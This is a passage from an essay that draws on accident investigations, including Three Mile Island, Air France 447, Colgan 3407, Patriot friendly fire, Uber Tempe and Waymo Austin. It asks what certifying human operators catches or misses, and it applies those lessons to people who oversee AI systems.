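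The same failure had occurred in 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor, where a relief valve stuck open and the operators throttled the emergency pumps. They found the leak in about twenty minutes, and the reactor was at low power, so it was not damaged. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so before the accident in Pennsylvania.

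Air France flight 447 also involved a failure that the crew had practised only in other conditions. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the Airbus A330's speed sensors over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. *Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) summarises the French investigators' conclusion that the startled pilots inadvertently pitched the nose up steeply and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

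The two co-pilots at the controls were licensed. They had practised for unreliable speed readings and for stalls, but never at cruising altitude, where the air is thin and the controls respond differently. The stall warning also misled them. It stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the computer to accept as valid, and started again when a pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to bring the problem back.

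### Practice that taught the wrong response

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 was approaching Buffalo, New York, with the autopilot on. The captain reduced power almost to idle, and in less than half a minute the aircraft slowed from about 180 knots to 131. The control column began to shake, which warns pilots that a stall is near. The correct response is to lower the nose, but within half a second the captain pulled back on the column.

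The wing then stalled. A device called a stick pusher activated three times to lower the nose, and the captain pulled against it. The first officer raised the flaps without being asked, which made matters worse. The recording ended 27 seconds after the first warning. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died.

The NTSB gave the captain's response as the probable cause, although it also found that both pilots were properly certified. The captain had passed a check on this type of aircraft less than three months earlier. The warning came early because the crew had set the system for icing but chosen a landing speed that didn't allow for it. The aircraft was still flying normally when the shaking began, and the captain stalled it by pulling back on the controls.

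Airline pilots had practised stalls for years, but the exercise was very different from this stall. In Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*, Roger Cox, a former airline pilot and NTSB investigator, explains that older simulators couldn't reproduce a full stall. Pilots therefore practised recovering at the first warning, and to pass they had to do so without losing height. The exercise became so predictable that they could all do it easily. A commenter on the article, who had taught at a large airline in the 1990s, said they had ignored company policy by teaching pilots to lower the nose first, and everyone still passed. If so, pilots could pass the check with either the right technique or the wrong one.

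Flight Safety Foundation's *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* (2010) reports that speakers at a 2010 seminar described the same problem. Pilots typically practised stalls in simulators at between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, but recent accidents had begun at high altitude or on approach. The autopilot was on in almost all the real events, and very few pilots had ever practised a stall with it on.

Cox and the NTSB disagree about how the captain's training related to the mistake. The NTSB found that the pull was inconsistent with the training and looked more like startle and confusion. Cox argues that it fit the goal of level flight, which the training rewarded. Both may be right. No instructor had told the captain to pull back in a stall, but a startled person may remember the goal of an exercise and forget the technique.

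An earlier accident supports Cox's view. In December 1996, an Airborne Express crew deliberately stalled a DC-8 on a test flight over Virginia. A senior manager had insisted that pilots recover with engine power instead of lowering the nose, and this had seemed to work in the company's simulator. The pilots left the nose high, and all six people on board died. Cox knew the pilot in command and had been sure he understood how to recover from a stall.

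The Colgan captain had also failed five flight tests or checks between 1991 and 2007 and had to repeat part of another. Each time, he passed or requalified within six weeks. He had told Colgan about only one of his three failures before he applied. The NTSB concluded that the company's electronic records were not detailed enough to reveal the trend.

The first officer missed the falling speed too and departed from the stall procedure, although she had an excellent reputation and captains who had flown with her thought she was ready for promotion. Both pilots were probably tired, and their instruments lacked features that would have made the falling speed more obvious.

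### A minute to overrule the machine

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

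A British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew was fully trained, but that the training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. It had also taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. The battery's own communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew had poor information about what else was in the air. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

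Ten days later, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy Hornet for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and Iraq fired comparatively few missiles. A crew trained mainly on drills where the target was a missile would have learned to fire far too readily for those conditions, for the same reason that people become quick to reject items when a test contains many faulty ones.

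Better training could have taught the crew to question the classification, but they would still have lacked the radio link. They also may not have been able to wait safely, because a minute's delay might have killed them if the track had been a real missile. Someone with ten seconds to approve or reject an AI system's action is in a similar position.

### Lapsed attention in a trained operator

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software repeatedly changed how it classified her and did not predict her path correctly. The operator behind the wheel was there to catch this kind of error.

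The operator had completed Uber's training in the classroom, on a test track and on public roads, and knew that the company banned phone use at the wheel. Federal investigators found that the operator looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, mostly at a phone streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

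No plausible examination would have caught the operator's habit of streaming television on duty, because operators don't do that in front of an examiner. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings. The company had also stopped putting a second person in its test cars a few months before the crash. The investigators blamed the crash on the operator's inattention and listed Uber's weak supervision and its failure to guard against complacency among the contributing causes. Regular video reviews would have been inexpensive and could have revealed the habit before the fatal crash.

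### Remote assistance in 2026

The NTSB's preliminary report on the school bus in Austin doesn't describe the training of the Waymo agent who answered "No". If Waymo's block on uncertified agents worked, this agent had passed a test for that type of request. The obvious question is whether the test included a bus that other drivers were ignoring. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

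The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and its software behaved correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer. All seven companies that replied to Senator Edward J. Markey said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office reasonably cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this.

Another Waymo case went better. After one of its cars hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, a remote agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. This shows that the agent could follow an emergency procedure, but it is weak evidence of how well agents detect problems, because a collision is much easier to notice than a misread scene.

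No equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates mistakes by people who review the work of AI agents, such as programs that write and run code. When one of these reviewers misses a failure, outsiders may never learn what training that person had.

### What a stricter certificate could have caught

Most of these accidents had several causes, but the table separates the main gap in each person's preparation from problems that no test could fix.

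| Case | Main gap in preparation | Problem outside the operators' control | Could a stricter certificate have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Never practised this kind of leak | Misleading valve light | Yes, with a new scenario |
| Air France 447 | Never practised the failure at cruising height | Stall warning that stopped and restarted | Probably, with a new scenario |
| Colgan 3407 | Practised stalls in a misleading form | Speed display with few warnings | Probably, with a surprise stall and a limit on retests |
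| Patriot, Tornado loss | Little practice with false alarms | A minute to decide and a poor link to headquarters | Partly |
| Uber, Tempe | None that an examination would show | Weak supervision and no second person | No |
| Waymo, Austin | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |

A higher pass mark would have made little difference in any of these cases, because the tests did not include the right scenario. The Colgan captain could have met a tougher standard for the scripted stall and still been unprepared for one that began on approach with the autopilot on. An employer should therefore worry more about which failures its test includes than about whether the pass mark is 80 or 90 per cent.

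Examiners could have based better scenarios on similar failures that had already happened. Operators had faced a stuck valve at Davis-Besse, and other Airbus crews had lost their speed readings at cruising altitude. Two years before the Colgan crash, the NTSB's *Crash of Pinnacle Airlines Flight 3701* (2007) had examined training in stall recognition and recovery, after the pilots of a regional jet stalled it at high altitude and lost both engines. Examiners of AI overseers can do the same by collecting near misses from other companies that use similar systems, because a single employer may not have had many.

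A limit on retests might have stopped the Colgan captain from flying, and repeated failure is a warning sign among young drivers too. But the NTSB's findings don't include how many captains with similar records flew safely throughout their careers. Without that figure, an airline can't tell how many good pilots it would lose by dismissing everyone who had failed five times. Extra training and closer supervision, which the NTSB recommended, make more sense than automatic dismissal.

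### Crews that coped

On 4 November 2010, an engine exploded on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 that had just left Singapore with 469 people on board. Fragments cut through the wing and damaged many of the aircraft's systems. The crew had trained for an engine failure, but not for dozens of warnings at once. They kept the aircraft steady and spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures. They landed almost two hours after take-off, with about 150 metres of runway to spare, and nobody was hurt.

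The crew's training and skill clearly helped, but so did their circumstances. Five pilots were in the cockpit, because one was assessing the captain and another was supervising the assessor. The aircraft was damaged but controllable, and the crew had time to think. The Air France co-pilots had only minutes, and their captain was out of the cockpit when the trouble began. Qantas 32 is good evidence that trained people can handle a failure nobody has rehearsed, but not that a lone overseer would do as well.

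Successful cases like this seldom get a long investigation, which makes certification look less effective than it is. If certified overseers stop 95 of every 100 dangerous failures and uncertified people would stop only 70, investigators would examine the five that got through and find a valid certificate every time. A reader could easily conclude from these accurate reports that certification was worthless.

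The Air France investigators partly avoided this problem by studying 13 earlier cases in which Airbus crews had lost reliable speed readings in cruise. All 13 crews kept control, although few followed the official procedure closely. Because the sample is so small, the true rate of losing control in this situation could be as high as one crew in five. Even at that rate, which would be alarming for an airline, most crews with ordinary training would cope.

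Knowing the outcome also makes the right action look obvious. The operators at Three Mile Island had more than a hundred alarms going off and didn't know which one mattered. Investigators can correct for hindsight by giving other qualified people the same problem. In 1989, United flight 232 lost all its hydraulic controls over Iowa. The crew crash-landed at Sioux City by adjusting engine power, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. Investigators later had other pilots attempt the landing in a simulator. The pilots could not do it reliably, so the investigators concluded that training for such a landing was impractical.

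Mike Gillen, an airline captain, ran a similar test with a high-altitude failure like the one on Air France 447. Jackman reports that nine crews of working airline pilots, given no special preparation, averaged 2.67 on a five-point scale, where 3 met the standard for an airline pilot's licence. These certified pilots performed slightly below the standard of their own licence when the failure surprised them, which is worrying, but all of them recovered control.

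Case reports help find gaps in a test, but they are poor for judging how well the test works overall. To judge that, an employer also has to record the failures its AI overseers catch.

### What changed after the accidents

The President's Commission recommended requiring candidates for an operator's licence to graduate from an accredited institution that offered emergency and simulator training. The American nuclear industry set up its own institute, which later accredited training programmes. Plants acquired simulators that matched their own control rooms, and new emergency procedures let operators respond to symptoms before they knew the cause. The NRC raised the overall pass mark for its written examination to 80 per cent, which it still uses.

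No American power reactor has had a comparable accident since Three Mile Island, and unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer. Better training probably contributed, but plants also improved their equipment and maintenance. The absence of a second meltdown is weaker evidence of reduced risk than it seems, because only about a tenth of the industry's operating years came before Three Mile Island. Even if the risk had never changed, a single such accident would have had about a one in ten chance of happening that early.

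After the Colgan crash, the NTSB called for pilots to practice full, unexpected stalls in which the autopilot disconnects, and for simulators that could reproduce them. The FAA issued new guidance in 2012 and changed its training rules in 2013, though airlines had until 2019 to comply fully. The industry also agreed on a single recovery procedure, and the working group behind it recommended repeating stall training at least every three years.

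Practising the new procedure in a simulator still doesn't guarantee that a pilot will recover from a stall in a real aircraft. Airbus gave four instructor pilots half an hour of teaching and a three-hour simulator session, and all four recovered correctly in the simulator. When they then stalled a real A320, one of them stalled it again during the recovery. Four people are too few to estimate a failure rate, but these were instructors who knew a stall was coming and had just practised recovering from one.

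Aviation Week has the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Cox counts 20 stall-induced accidents in the United States from 1996 to 2008, four in large jets and 16 in turboprops. In the more than ten years between the Colgan crash and the article, no airline pilot had an accident from mishandling a stall. Cox concludes that the reforms "unequivocally" worked for airlines.

That claim is too confident, because the accidents stopped in 2009, several years before the new training began. If the earlier rate of about 1.5 a year had continued, four years without an accident would have been very unlikely, so something else had probably changed already. Publicity about Colgan may have made pilots more careful. The 20 earlier accidents may also include some that didn't involve airlines. Congress also greatly increased the flying experience new airline co-pilots needed, and that change took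 effect in the same year as the new training rules.

Two incidents from 2012 and 2013 are better evidence for the reforms. In each, regional airline pilots failed to recognise a stall and pulled back, as the Colgan captain had, but eventually recovered. The mistake therefore persisted after Colgan, and Cox reports no airline case of it since the new training began. Two incidents are a small base for a comparison, but they are more informative than a count of crashes because they involve the behaviour that the training was meant to change.
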